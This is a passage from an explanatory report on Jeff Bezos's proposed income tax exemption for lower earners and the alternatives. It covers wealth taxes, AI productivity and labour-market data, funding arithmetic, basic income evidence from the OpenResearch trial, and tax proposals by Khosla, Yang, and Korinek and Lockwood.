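Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont accepted Bezos's invitation to a debate. Common Dreams reported that he proposed a 5% annual tax on wealth, meaning everything a person owns minus debts. Bezos would pay about $14 billion in the first year, roughly 70 times his average annual federal tax bill in 2014–2018, and would have $269 billion left. Sanders would use the revenue for childcare, wider Medicare coverage and a minimum starting salary of $60,000 for public school teachers. New York already pays new teachers more than that, so the teacher in Queens would probably gain more from the childcare. Sanders has also argued for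 sending people money directly. Gioino (2026) reported his claim that 938 people stand between most working Americans and a $3,000 cheque.

A wealth tax avoids the problem of unrealised gains because it doesn't depend on income. Its main difficulties are valuing private companies and stopping people from leaving the country or moving their wealth abroad. Several European countries have abandoned their wealth taxes.

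### California's vote on a billionaire tax

In November 2026, Californians rejected Proposition 40, which would have imposed a one-time tax of 5% on the wealth of residents worth more than $1 billion, mostly to pay for healthcare. The vote was 52.8% to 47.2% against, according to the count reported on 9 November in *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California’s wealth tax. It worked* (Hwang, 2026). Voters also narrowly passed Proposition 42, which bans the state from taxing financial assets in future unless another ballot measure reverses the ban.

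The healthcare workers' union behind Proposition 40 expected it to raise $100 billion. Billionaires spent $378 million against it, less than 0.4% of what they would have owed on that estimate. The economist Emmanuel Saez, who co-wrote the study that put billionaires' tax rate at 24%, disclosed in *California Billionaires* (Boll, Saez and Zucman, 2026) that he gave the campaign unpaid advice on the measure's design.

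Opponents outspent supporters by more than ten to one, so it is uncertain how people would have voted after a more equal campaign. Opposition from Governor Gavin Newsom and the California Teachers Association, both usually allies of the left, also influenced the result. So did critics' warnings that billionaires would leave and California would lose their income tax, a serious risk for a state that depends heavily on rich taxpayers.

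The same California voters chose to keep a higher tax rate on incomes above $371,000 indefinitely, to fund education, according to ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026). Washington's voters upheld a 9.9% tax on household income above $1 million, and Colorado's adopted higher rates for high earners. These results are encouraging for Van Hollen's surtax on high incomes, but it would collect little from a billionaire who reports little income. The union says it will try again in 2028 if the legislature doesn't find another way to fund healthcare.

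### Should everyone pay something?

Some people would oppose the exemption even if Congress taxed the rich enough to pay for it, because they think citizens who pay nothing lose their stake in government. Bregman made the left-wing version of this argument to Bezos on X. He wrote that the Nordic countries have the strongest welfare states and "tax everyone, including nurses". He argued that the middle class defends a system it pays into, and that welfare programs only for the poor end up being low quality.

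Bregman worries that people who pay no income tax will end up with too little government, while American conservatives tend to fear that they will vote for too much. Mitt Romney, the Republican candidate for president in 2012, told donors at a private event that 47% of Americans would vote for Barack Obama whatever happened. He said they depended on the government and paid no income tax, so his promise of lower taxes wouldn't appeal to them. In 2022, Senator Rick Scott of Florida released a plan to raise taxes on people with low and middle incomes. According to Wamhoff, Scott suggested that those who pay no income tax lack "skin in the game".

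Romney's version described these people badly. Many Americans who owe no income tax are retired, and most voters over 65 chose Romney. Others are parents who will owe tax again when their children grow up. Wamhoff adds that the group also includes childless workers who earn less than the standard deduction but still pay payroll tax.

People exempted from federal income tax would also still pay substantial other taxes. The single Amazon worker in Queens would owe about $7,800 a year in payroll, state and city taxes, or 15% of wages, plus sales tax. If paying taxes makes people watch how governments spend, this worker would presumably still do so.

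Supporters of the objection can answer that payroll tax mainly buys a future pension and health insurance, and that state taxes pay for state services, so someone exempt from federal income tax would contribute little to the army, the courts or the interest on the national debt. This is a better argument, but it assumes that voters keep track of which tax pays for what. Americans also had a stake in their government when most of them owed no federal income tax. The tax originally fell on the rich, and in 1918 only 15% of American families owed any, according to a historian cited by ProPublica.

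One experiment offers direct evidence that taxing people makes them more politically active. Jonathan Weigel's *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (2020) studied a property tax campaign in a large city in the Democratic Republic of Congo. The government sent collectors to a random selection of the city's 356 neighbourhoods. The share of owners who paid rose from 0.1% to 11.6%. Residents of the taxed neighbourhoods were about 5 percentage points more likely to attend a public meeting or submit an evaluation of the government, an increase of roughly 31%.

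Because the neighbourhoods were chosen at random, the tax campaign very likely caused the difference. But for most residents, it was the first time the state had registered them or asked them for a formal tax. An American worker who stopped paying one of several taxes would still file a return and see deductions on every payslip, so any loss of political interest would probably be much smaller. Most people in the taxed neighbourhoods also didn't pay, which suggests that being asked to pay mattered at least as much as paying.

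The classic evidence for Bregman's version is *The Paradox of Redistribution and Strategies of Equality* (1998), by the Swedish sociologists Walter Korpi and Joakim Palme. They compared welfare systems in rich countries and found that those aimed narrowly at the poor reduced poverty and inequality less than those that covered everyone. They argued that this was because the middle class supports generous programmes when it benefits from them, so the total budget is larger. Later researchers, including Ive Marx and colleagues in *The Paradox of Redistribution Revisited* (2013), found the pattern much weaker in newer data.

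However, Korpi and Palme studied who receives benefits. Bezos proposes to change who pays tax, and he didn't suggest restricting any programme to the poor. The American programmes that most resemble the Nordic model are Social Security and Medicare, which nearly all workers pay into and later benefit from. His exemption would leave both as they are. Congress could also combine it with wider benefits if it raised the money elsewhere.

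The Nordic comparison is harder to answer when it comes to raising that money. Denmark gets about half of its tax revenue from individual income tax, and when it reformed that tax in 1987, it lowered the top and middle rates and raised the bottom one. Countries that want services on this scale seem to need substantial taxes from ordinary workers, because the rich don't have enough income to pay for everything. Exempting half of American filers would make such a system harder to build later, since Congress would first have to take back a tax cut from tens of millions of voters. Bezos might see that as an advantage, because he thinks the government already spends too much.

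Congress could meet the objection that everyone should have a stake in government by charging everyone a token amount, say $50 a year. The Amazon worker would still save $4,010. Bezos would presumably refuse, because he told Sorkin that zero is a better number than $1. Both he and his critics think people would react differently to a tiny charge than to none. Bezos expects that paying nothing would give struggling workers a better start, while his critics fear that those workers would come to think the government doesn't concern them.

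## "AI productivity": what Bezos predicts and what the figures show

Bezos expects AI to make people so productive that many can afford to work less, leaving employers short of staff. So far, American productivity is growing at an ordinary pace, profits are growing much faster than the economy, and there is little sign of a labour shortage. Higher productivity could help pay for the tax exemption, though Bezos hasn't made that argument. If AI made the economy about 2% larger than it would otherwise be, the extra revenue could replace the income tax the lower-earning half pays, depending on how the government taxes profits.

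### The forecast and its later versions

Bezos's forecast on CNBC has five steps, though he didn't set them out in order:

1. AI greatly increases what each worker can produce.
2. Food, new houses and other goods become cheaper.
3. Families that now need two incomes can live on one.
4. In many of those families, one person stops working.
5. Employers run short of staff.

Bezos explained the first step by comparing a software engineer to someone who is digging out a basement with a shovel and is about to get a bulldozer.

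On 17 June, Bezos repeated the prediction at VivaTech, a technology conference in Paris, but gave a different reason for it. *‘AI is going to create a labor shortage’* (Gioino, 2026) reported him as saying that people have "endless" things they want to do and that AI will lower the barriers holding them back. Fox Business' *Jeff Bezos predicts AI will create a labor shortage* quoted him as saying we have "an endless set of things to invent". He was now predicting a shortage because there would be more work to do, whereas in May he had expected fewer people to want jobs. Both could happen, but more work would show up as a rise in hiring, and less interest in jobs as people leaving work by choice.

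In October, he returned to the first version in an interview with Bret Baier of Fox News. He said some people will find they can support a family on three days' work a week (Fore, 2026, *Jeff Bezos says a 3-day workweek and more single-income households*). He also said that in other families one partner might stop working, and that "it's going to be difficult to hire people".

Press accounts of the two later appearances don't show Bezos connecting the forecast to his tax proposal. Sunil (2026), in *Jeff Bezos says AI will create labor shortages, not displace human workers*, mentioned his tax comments only as another subject that had recently caused discussion. Bezos's answer to Sorkin about basic income seems to be the only time he linked AI to the tax cut.

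### One gain, four possible outcomes

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. It can rise without making workers or customers better off. For example, ten accountants each complete one tax return an hour, for which their firm charges $50 and pays them $30. New software then lets each complete two an hour. The example assumes the software is free and the firm has no other costs.

| | Staff | Returns per hour | Price per return | Hourly wage | Firm's hourly profit |
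|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the software | 10 | 10 | $50 | $30 | $200 |
| Lower prices | 10 | 20 | $25 | $30 | $200 |
| Higher wages | 10 | 20 | $50 | $80 | $200 |
| Higher profits | 10 | 20 | $50 | $30 | $700 |
| Fewer jobs | 5 | 10 | $50 | $30 | $350 |

The software doubles labour productivity in all four cases. Strong competition would push the firm to cut prices, and a shortage of accountants would push it to raise wages. Demand for tax returns is limited because most people need only one a year, so this firm might well end up with fewer staff. A firm that designs kitchens might find twice as many customers at half the price, which is closer to what Bezos described in Paris.

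His forecast depends on lower prices or higher wages, because a family can't give up an income if the whole gain goes to its employer. The bulldozer comparison leaves out this problem because the person in his example is digging the basement of their own house, so they keep all the time they save. Someone who digs basements for a wage might get to drive the bulldozer or lose their job to the person who does.

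### Is productivity rising?

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* gave the first official estimate of productivity growth for the year to the third quarter of 2026, which was 2.1%. The bureau has since raised it to 2.4%, according to Reuters' *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (2026). That is slightly above the average of a little over 2% since the Second World War.

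In the third quarter alone, productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9%, which would be exceptional if it lasted. But quarterly figures are volatile. Productivity grew at the same rate in the third quarter of 2025, when *The Daily Dish*, a newsletter from the centre-right policy group American Action Forum, asked whether this was a lasting change or another blip. Over the next three quarters, growth averaged only about 1.6%.

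It is also unclear how much of the growth comes from better technology. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington research group CSIS, cites total factor productivity, the part of growth left over after accounting for additional work and equipment. The San Francisco branch of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, also adjusts this measure for how hard companies are working their existing staff and machines. The adjusted measure grew by 0.07% in the year to early 2026, while output per hour grew by about 2.5%.

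This is good evidence that the country has not yet found a much more efficient way of working, but it doesn't rule out an effect from AI. A worker who digs with a bulldozer produces more per hour, but total factor productivity excludes the part of that gain that statisticians credit to the machine. Statisticians may be treating some of the gain from AI computers the same way.

AI also adds to GDP, the value of what the country produces, because companies are building data centres. Investment in information-processing equipment and software grew by 16.5% in the year to the third quarter of 2025 (IMF, 2026). The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that without this kind of investment the economy would have grown at an annual rate of only 0.1% in the first half of that year (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*).

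Companies import much of the equipment for AI, and GDP doesn't include imports, so figures like Furman's can give the false impression that AI is responsible for nearly all American growth. They also measure spending on building AI, whereas Bezos's forecast is about what happens when people use it.

### Will goods get cheaper?

Bezos predicted falling prices only for certain goods. This is plausible, since computers and televisions became much cheaper over decades while the general price level rose. Labour is a large part of most companies' costs, so higher productivity should allow them to charge less. Labour costs per unit of output fell at an annual rate of 2.0% in the third quarter of 2026, but were 1.8% higher than a year earlier.

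In a University of Chicago poll of 45 economists, reported by American Action Forum, almost 60% thought AI would lower inflation by less than 0.2 percentage points over the next two years. In December 2026, Reuters expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates again, which central banks normally do when they think prices are rising too fast.

AI is also creating shortages. The computing power of leading AI chips has become cheaper over time, but a Federal Reserve (2026) analysis describes the fast memory they need as a growing bottleneck. A memory shortage can also raise the prices of other products that use memory chips, at least until manufacturers build more factories.

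Housing is the hardest test of Bezos's prediction because rent is the expense he mentions most. Cheaper construction would help, but in Queens land makes up a large part of the cost of a home. Bezos told Sorkin that rents are high because governments restrict building through zoning and permits. He suggested that AI could decide on a building permit in ten seconds instead of months or years. AI could probably check plans against the rules much faster than officials do, which would save builders money. But a faster decision would not get a block of flats approved where the zoning rules allow only a two-storey house.

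Care is another expense that may not get cheaper. A nurse can't look after twice as many patients just because software engineers write twice as much code. If wages rise in the rest of the economy, hospitals have to pay nurses more to keep them, so they charge more. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who described it in the 1960s. The nurse in Queens could get a raise without any change in how she works, but her patients could face higher bills, and so could parents who pay for childcare.

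### Who has gained so far

Employees received 49.6% of gross domestic income as pay and benefits in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). Gross domestic income is all the income earned from production in the country, and in principle it equals GDP. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) noted that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half of this income.

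AI can't have caused most of this decline. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* uses a slightly different measure, which covers businesses and also counts part of what self-employed people earn. Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve said in a speech that this share stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001 (EconoTimes, *US labor share of national income falls to record low*, 2026). Economists have proposed many explanations for the fall, including import competition, weaker unions and the growth of very large companies.

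But profits have recently grown much faster than the economy. Corporate earnings rose 23% in a year to $4.42 trillion, or 13.37% of GDP, while GDP grew 6% before adjusting for inflation, according to EconoTimes' *Corporate Earnings Rise to 13.37% of U.S. GDP* (2026). Earnings therefore rose by about $830 billion and GDP by about $1.9 trillion, so the increase in earnings equaled about 44% of the increase in GDP. This is closest to "higher profits" in the accounting example.

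The changes in productivity and labour costs imply that workers' hourly pay and benefits did rise over the year, by about 4.2% before inflation. Companies may also have to share more of their profits later, when rivals catch up and start competing on price, though nothing in the current figures suggests that this has started. It would be unfair to reject a long-term forecast just because workers haven't yet received most of the gain.

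### Living on one income

For a three-day week to pay as much as five days do now, output per hour would have to rise by two-thirds, because five divided by three is 1.67. The table shows how long that would take, assuming that workers receive the whole increase as pay and that the two partners in a family now earn the same.

| Goal, with no loss of income | Increase needed in output per hour | Time at 2.4% a year | Growth needed to get there in ten years |
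|---|---|---|---|
| Three-day week | 67% | 22 years | 5.2% a year |
| One earner instead of two | 100% | 29 years | 7.2% a year |

With productivity growth of 2.4% a year, a child born now could reach both goals by the age of 30, without any acceleration from AI. But their family would then have only today's standard of living, while neighbours who kept working full-time would have much more.

History suggests that most people choose to have more rather than work less. *Jeff Bezos predicts AI could let families live on one paycheck* (Murray-Sterzel, 2026) cites Pew Research Center figures showing that both parents worked full-time in 52% of American couples with children under 18 in 2025, up from 31% in 1975. American output per hour more than doubled over the same period, so by Bezos's reasoning the share should have fallen.

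It rose instead partly because many women wanted careers that employers had previously denied them. For many families, pay also rose more slowly than productivity, while housing and childcare became more expensive. But the forecast has a more general problem. A higher wage makes it easier to afford time off, but it also means giving up more pay for each hour off. Economists call these the income effect and the substitution effect, and they can't tell from theory alone which will be stronger. Cheaper goods have the same two effects, since each hour's pay buys more.

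Even if many people did leave work, the shortage might not last. Employers who couldn't find staff would offer higher pay, and some who had left would come back.

### A shortage of workers, or of jobs?

American employers added an average of 63,000 jobs a month in the third quarter of 2026 and cut jobs in November, though Reuters reported that economists dismissed this as a blip. Reuters also suggested that the surge in productivity could explain slow hiring in a fast-growing economy. Companies that get more from each hour of work can expand without hiring many people.

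Pay growth seems to be slowing, which suggests that a shortage of workers isn't the reason for slow hiring. Employers competing for scarce workers would normally raise pay faster. Judging by the figures for productivity and labour costs, hourly pay and benefits grew at an annual rate of roughly 2.8% in the third quarter, compared with 4.2% over the whole year.

The number of jobs AI has eliminated is harder to measure. According to Allwork.Space (2026), US employers announced 97,006 job cuts in May 2026, and the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas linked 40% of them, or about 39,000, to AI. Gioino cited a much lower estimate from the bank Goldman Sachs that AI was eliminating about 16,000 American jobs a month. Announcements are a poor guide because companies don't carry out every cut they announce, and chief executives look better if they blame new technology rather than weak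 sales or bad planning.

At Goldman's rate, AI would eliminate about 190,000 jobs a year, or roughly 0.1% of all American jobs. A healthy economy can absorb losses this small, but Goldman found that they fell hardest on entry-level and young workers. Even these numbers may be too low, since a company that recruits fewer graduates has no lay-offs to announce. Bezos justifies the tax cut mainly as a way to give people a better start, so the people he most wants to help hold the jobs most at risk.

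Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, made the best-known opposing forecast. Murray-Sterzel recalled that Amodei told Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate about half of all entry-level office jobs within five years and raise unemployment to 10–20%. Gioino wrote that Amodei and Sam Altman had since walked back their predictions as their companies prepared to sell shares to the public.

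That might be a reason to doubt the softer versions, but Bezos also stands to gain from optimism. Investors have put $12 billion into Prometheus, and customers may be more willing to buy AI tools if they believe workers will benefit. It is better to judge the forecasts by what happens. Amodei's original forecast has more than three years to run, and current job losses are far below what it would require. Bezos gave no dates, so it is hard to say what would prove him wrong.

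Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates is closer to Bezos on where AI will lead, and has suggested that people might eventually work only two days a week. But in August 2026 he warned that the change would be "one of the most turbulent times in human history". Bezos's account is perhaps weakest on this transition. When Sorkin asked about its downsides, Bezos talked about building permits. He compares AI to the plough and the steam engine, which made the world richer but didn't help everyone immediately. A 50-year-old who loses a job can't wait a generation for wages to recover.

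### Amazon's job cuts

Amazon has cut about 30,000 corporate jobs since October 2025, the largest reduction in its history. The Washington Examiner's *Bezos says AI will create labor shortages, not unemployment* put the cuts at about 10% of Amazon's office staff and described them as "partly due to AI". When Sorkin raised the lay-offs, Bezos replied that they were "not because of AI".

Andy Jassy, who runs Amazon, has given more than one explanation for its job cuts. The Miami Herald's *Jeff Bezos sends a strong message to AI-worried US workers* reported that he presented the latest cuts as a way to improve the company's culture and correct earlier over-hiring. But in June 2025, a few months before the cuts began, he told staff that Amazon would cut back the number of employees in some existing roles and add staff for other kinds of work.

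These statements don't quite contradict each other. Amazon could have hired too many people during the pandemic, dismissed them for that reason, and still expect AI to replace others later. Both explanations would be partly true if Amazon also made the cuts because of what it expected AI to be able to do soon. Outsiders can't easily check, because the company doesn't publish which tasks the 30,000 people did or who does them now.

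Amazon probably did not cut staff mainly to pay for AI. Some people suspect it did, because the company plans to spend more than $200 billion this year, mostly on data centres. But if each job cost Amazon $200,000 a year, which is a guess, cutting 30,000 jobs would save $6 billion a year, or about 3% of that spending.

One company's lay-offs can't disprove a forecast about the whole economy. People laid off by Amazon may find other work, and its spending creates jobs for electricians and chip designers. But Bezos is Amazon's executive chairman, and the company is further ahead with AI than most. If AI were about to cause a shortage of office workers, Amazon should be among the first to notice, and it would have good reason to keep the ones it had.

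### Paying for the exemption with growth

Bezos has never argued that AI could pay for his tax cut, but someone who shares his optimism could make a reasonable case:

1. AI will make the economy larger than it would otherwise have been.
2. The federal government collects part of any additional income in tax.
3. The bottom half's income tax is only about $90 billion a year.

Therefore a modest amount of extra growth could replace it, without higher tax rates or spending cuts.

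The corporate earnings figures put GDP at about $33 trillion. Federal revenue is $5.40 trillion, so the government collects about 16 cents of every dollar produced. If it collected the same share of the extra income, the calculation would be:

$90 billion ÷ 0.163 ≈ $550 billion

That is about 1.7% of GDP. If AI raised annual economic growth by half a percentage point, the economy would be that much larger in under four years than it would have been otherwise. This forecast is far less ambitious than Bezos's, and many economists who think his predictions are exaggerated would find it believable.

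But the calculation assumes that the government taxes income from AI at the usual rate. The federal government collects both income tax and payroll tax on wages, while it taxes company profits at 21%, and many companies pay less after deductions. If AI moves income from workers to shareholders, the government could collect less tax on that income, even as it gains revenue from growth.

Suppose the government collects 25 cents of each dollar of wages and 15 cents of each dollar of profit, and that all the growth from AI becomes profit. Replacing $90 billion would then require the following:

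| Existing income that moves from wages to profits | Extra output needed | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| None | $600 billion | 1.8% |
| $330 billion (1% of GDP) | $820 billion | 2.5% |
| $990 billion (3% of GDP) | $1,260 billion | 3.8% |

In the last row, for example, the government collects $189 billion on the new profits but loses 10 cents on each dollar of the $990 billion that used to be wages, leaving $90 billion. If all the growth went to wages and no existing wages shifted to profits, $360 billion of growth would be enough.

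The growth argument therefore works best if Bezos is right that workers will share in the gains, although they would then need the tax cut less. If most of the gains go to profits instead, the government would have to tax profits more effectively to pay for the cut. Collecting the full 21% on all new profits would reduce the required extra output to about $430 billion, as long as wages didn't fall.

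The 2025 budget law lets companies deduct the full cost of new equipment, including AI servers, in the year they buy it. Companies spending heavily on data centres can therefore report large profits to shareholders and owe little tax on them for now. Their deductions will be smaller in later years, so part of this tax is only delayed.

Much of the gain from AI may also come as higher share prices, which the income tax doesn't reach until the owner sells. Bezos's fortune is an example. CBS News put it at $279 billion in May, and Fore put it at $365 billion in October, after a funding round valued Blue Origin at $140 billion. The two estimates may use different methods, but the $86 billion difference is almost as much as the exemption would cost in a year.

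Relying on growth has two further problems. First, official budget forecasts already assume that productivity will rise, so only growth beyond those forecasts would bring in revenue that isn't already counted. Second, faster growth often goes with higher interest rates, because companies borrow more to invest. If the government had to pay a quarter of a percentage point more on its $32.3 trillion of debt, the extra interest would eventually cost about $81 billion a year, nearly as much as the exemption.

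Congress could reduce the risk by passing the exemption now but delaying it until federal revenue had risen by a certain amount, as some states have done with their own income tax cuts. The nurse and the Amazon worker would then have to keep paying income tax until the boom Bezos expects.

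## Tax relief or a basic income, if AI replaces work

An income tax exemption helps only people who owe income tax. Someone who lost a job to AI and had no other income would get nothing from Bezos's proposal. A universal basic income (UBI) of $1,000 a month would reach that person, but paying it to every adult would cost about 36 times as much as the exemption. Large job losses would reduce the government's main source of revenue, so several technology leaders want to tax capital more. One of them, the investor Vinod Khosla, has cited AI as a reason for an exemption much like Bezos's.

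### Bezos's "yet"

Bezos told Sorkin that he would rather stop taxing the nurse than introduce a UBI, adding, "We don't need to give her universal income yet," according to CNBC's transcript. His answer assumes that she still has a job and owes income tax.

That is a reasonable assumption if AI causes the labour shortage he expects. But people who call for a basic income because of AI are usually worried about workers who can't find a job, and for those workers a tax cut is no substitute for a basic income. So Bezos's case for choosing the exemption over a basic income depends on his forecast, although his case for the exemption itself doesn't. The word "yet" suggests he might accept a basic income later, but he didn't say what would change his mind.

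Bezos may also have doubts about cash payments in general. Earlier in the interview, he said charity should make people independent, citing shelters for homeless families, which he funds with about $100 million a year. He didn't say whether UBI would do this, but its opponents often argue that it would discourage people from working.

### What four people would get

The table compares the two policies for four single people without children. The part-time worker earns less than the standard deduction. The programmer lost a $150,000 job last year and has only unemployment benefits, which count as taxable income. The retiree lives on Social Security, which is tax-free for someone with so little other income. The basic income is also tax-free.

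| Person | Income this year | Yearly gain from a zero rate | Yearly gain from $1,000 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | $75,000 | $7,670 if the limit includes her, otherwise $0 | $12,000 |
| Part-time worker | $15,000 | $0 | $12,000 |
| Laid-off programmer | $20,000 | $390 | $12,000 |
| Retiree | $24,000 | $0 | $12,000 |

The exemption would be worth most to the person with the highest income, but only if Congress set the limit above her salary. The programmer would get no relief in the year of the job loss if a $150,000 job ended in late June, because the $75,000 already earned that year would be too much to qualify.

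The basic income would give the nurse the $1,000 a month that Bezos said she could use for rent or groceries. But the United States has about 270 million adults, so the government would need $3.2 trillion a year, more than the individual income tax raises. Even if Congress taxed the money back from the richer half, the cost would be $1.6 trillion, compared with about $90 billion for the exemption.

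Divided among all adults, $90 billion would give each person only $28 a month. If the government gave it only to people who had lost their jobs, it could pay 7.5 million of them $1,000 a month. At the rate Goldman Sachs estimated, AI would take almost 40 years to eliminate that many American jobs.

### The OpenResearch trial

The best American evidence on a payment of this size comes from OpenResearch, a non-profit linked to Sam Altman. From late 2020 to late 2023, it gave 1,000 people in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month to spend as they liked. A control group of 2,000 people received $50 a month. People were assigned to the two groups at random, so later differences between the groups were very likely due to the money.

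According to the Pathways to Work Evidence Clearinghouse, a US government database, participants were aged 21 to 40 and had household incomes of up to three times the federal poverty level. The payments counted as gifts, so recipients owed no tax on them, and new laws in the study areas protected recipients from losing other benefits. The trial excluded households that received federal disability payments or lived in public housing.

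In the first published results, from 2024, recipients worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the control group and were 2 percentage points less likely to be in the labour force. Excluding the payments, their income was about $1,500 a year lower. They received $11,400 a year more in payments than the control group, so their other income was lower by about 13 cents for each extra dollar. Their partners also worked slightly less.

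Workplace Insight's *If you offer people universal basic income, they work less* emphasised the freedom to study, care for relatives or look for more meaningful work. But on average, recipients used most of the extra time for leisure, and the researchers found no improvement in the quality of recipients' jobs.

Recipients spent about $310 a month more than the control group, with the largest increases in food, rent and transport. Futurism quoted the finding that stress, mental distress and food insecurity fell significantly in the first year, but the effects faded in the second and third. OpenResearch concluded that cash alone can't solve problems such as chronic illness, a lack of childcare or expensive housing.

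These results are disappointing for anyone who hoped that $1,000 a month would transform poor people's lives. They also give little support to the fear that recipients would stop working. People would probably have to gain much more than $12,000 a year before enough of them chose to leave work to cause the labour shortage Bezos expects.

The exemption would have helped the people in the trial less than the cash payments did. A single person earning $30,000 would save $1,420 a year, about an eighth of what recipients got. But the exemption would encourage work more than a cash payment does.

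The trial can't show what would happen if every adult received the money permanently. Landlords might raise rents, and the government would have to raise taxes to pay for the program. Most participants could find work if they wanted it, unlike people in an economy where AI did most jobs. University of Chicago Urban Labs noted that the early results don't cover benefits to others in the household, including children. OpenResearch has since released three years of survey data, described in *What would happen if we asked bigger questions?*, so other researchers can check its findings and look for effects it missed.

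### How job losses would affect tax revenue

Suppose a company replaces the programmer who earns $150,000 with an AI service that costs $30,000 a year. Before the change, the federal government collected $24,734 in income tax and $22,950 in payroll tax from the programmer and the company, or about $47,700 in total. The company now saves about $131,500 a year. If it keeps the saving as profit and pays the full 21% corporate tax, the government collects about $27,600.

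Shareholders may owe more tax if the company pays them dividends, but pension funds and many other investors owe none. The government would lose revenue just when more people needed help.

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, calculated the most a government could raise by taxing wages. In their model, it depends on labour's share of national income, *s*, and on how strongly people respond to take-home pay, *ε*:

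maximum revenue as a share of GDP = *s* ÷ (1 + *εs*)

If *ε* is 0.5, which is an assumption, a 10% rise in take-home pay leads people to work about 5% more. The formula then gives these results:

| Labour's share of income | Tax rate that raises the most | Maximum revenue, share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 77% | 46% |
| 50% | 80% | 40% |
| 25% | 89% | 22% |
| 10% | 95% | 10% |

American governments at all levels now collect about 25% of GDP. If labour's share fell below about 29%, no tax on wages could raise that much. Workers still receive about half of national income, so this is a distant prospect. Korinek and Lockwood also point out that AI could enlarge the economy so much that wages and the tax on them rise in dollars even as labour's share shrinks.

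### Taxing what people spend

Korinek and Lockwood recommend relying more on consumption taxes as labour's share of income falls. A 25% tax on purchases has almost the same effect as a 20% tax on wages and existing wealth, because either one leaves someone with $100 able to buy $80 of goods. A founder who lives on loans would also pay the consumption tax whenever they spent the borrowed money.

On its own, this tax would be hard on the low earners Bezos wants to help. But in the model, the revenue funds a basic income, paid equally to everyone. American consumption is about $22 trillion a year, so a tax of roughly 15% on all of it could fund $1,000 a month for every adult. The next table shows what the four people would gain if they spent all their income and shops added the full tax to their prices.

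| Person | Payment | Consumption tax | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | $12,000 | $8,800 | $3,200 |
| Part-time worker | $12,000 | $3,400 | $8,600 |
| Laid-off programmer | $12,000 | $4,100 | $7,900 |
| Retiree | $12,000 | $4,700 | $7,300 |

The nurse would therefore gain more from an exemption that included her, as long as someone else paid for it. The other three would do much better with the basic income, even after helping to fund it. In practice, the tax rate would have to be higher, because governments usually leave some consumption, such as rent and healthcare, untaxed.

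*Token Taxes* argues for a surcharge on AI use at the point of sale, partly because it would raise money where people use AI, even if the company runs its models abroad. Korinek and Lockwood would limit such a charge to AI services that people buy for themselves, so a chatbot subscriber would pay it but a hospital using AI to read scans would not. They prefer this to taxing robots and computing equipment, which they oppose at this stage because it would discourage useful investment.

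They also consider a more extreme future in which AI systems own most capital and reinvest what they produce. People would then consume too little for a consumption tax to reach most of the economy's output. The government would have to tax AI capital directly, taking part of it each year and leaving the rest to grow. In their simplest version, the best rate is about 4% of the capital a year. Other plausible assumptions about how people value future consumption raise it to 11%.

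Korinek is an unpaid member of an advisory council at Anthropic. Brookings, the research group that published the paper, said Anthropic had no input into the analysis. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, thought it possible or even probable that such powerful AI would change public finance as much as the introduction of the modern income tax did.

### Khosla's exemption below $100,000

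In February 2026, three months before Bezos's interview, Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, proposed ending federal income tax on incomes below $100,000, starting in 2030. He argued that AI "will favor capital over labor", so the government should stop taxing capital gains at lower rates than wages (Fortune, 2026). A single person with $150,000 of long-term gains and no other income now owes about $12,700 in federal income tax, while the programmer owed almost twice that on the same amount in wages, plus payroll tax.

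His limit would include the nurse, so it fits Bezos's example better than Bezos's own proposal does. But a strict cutoff would create a much larger income cliff, because a single filer on $100,000 owes $13,170.

The main objection is that the plan may not pay for itself. Gioino (2026), in *Vinod Khosla thinks future presidential candidates should run on removing income tax*, estimated that people below the limit pay "at most" $1 trillion to $1.4 trillion in income tax, which is far too high. Khosla expects about 125 million taxpayers to benefit. The lowest-earning 76.5 million pay about $90 billion. Even if each of the others paid as much as a single person earning $100,000, the total would be about $730 billion. If they paid an average of $6,000 each, the total would be about $380 billion.

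Khosla's change would raise the top tax rate on capital gains from 20% to 37%. At 17 cents more per dollar, raising $380 billion would require people to report about $2.2 trillion a year in gains taxed at the top rate. A higher rate would also give owners more reason not to sell. Gioino cites research showing that households reported on their tax returns less than a fifth of their $116 trillion in gains from 1954 to 2021.

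Khosla has a partial answer. According to TechSpot, he said the plan would need "a few other tweaks" and suggested ending tax-free borrowing against unrealised gains. These tweaks would probably have to raise much of the money.

The exemption would not help people without jobs, but Khosla doesn't offer it as a permanent solution. City AM's *OpenAI investor calls for tax overhaul as AI reshapes jobs market* reported that he expects AI to be able to do 80% of the tasks in 80% of jobs within 25 years, and that he thinks a basic income will eventually become necessary. Bezos's "yet" is also compatible with tax relief first and a basic income later, though Bezos expects much less disruption.

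### Yang's tax on machines

Andrew Yang also supports the exemption, but for a different reason. According to VladTV, he argues that taxing labour discourages hiring, while AI and robots do more and more work that generates little tax revenue. He wants to tax AI companies instead of workers.

This is a better argument for cutting payroll tax than income tax. Amazon pays about $3,980 in payroll tax on top of the entry-level worker's $52,000, and none on a robot. An income tax exemption would raise the worker's take-home pay without directly making them cheaper to employ. Yang could reply that employers might eventually offer lower wages if workers kept more of their pay, but then the workers would lose part of the benefit.

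A tax on AI companies' profits would also raise little from companies that report losses, as fast-growing ones often do. Taxing sales or use would avoid that problem. In his 2020 campaign, Yang planned to pay for a basic income of $1,000 a month partly with a 10% tax on consumption, which is closer to what Korinek and Lockwood recommend.

### Musk's "universal high income"

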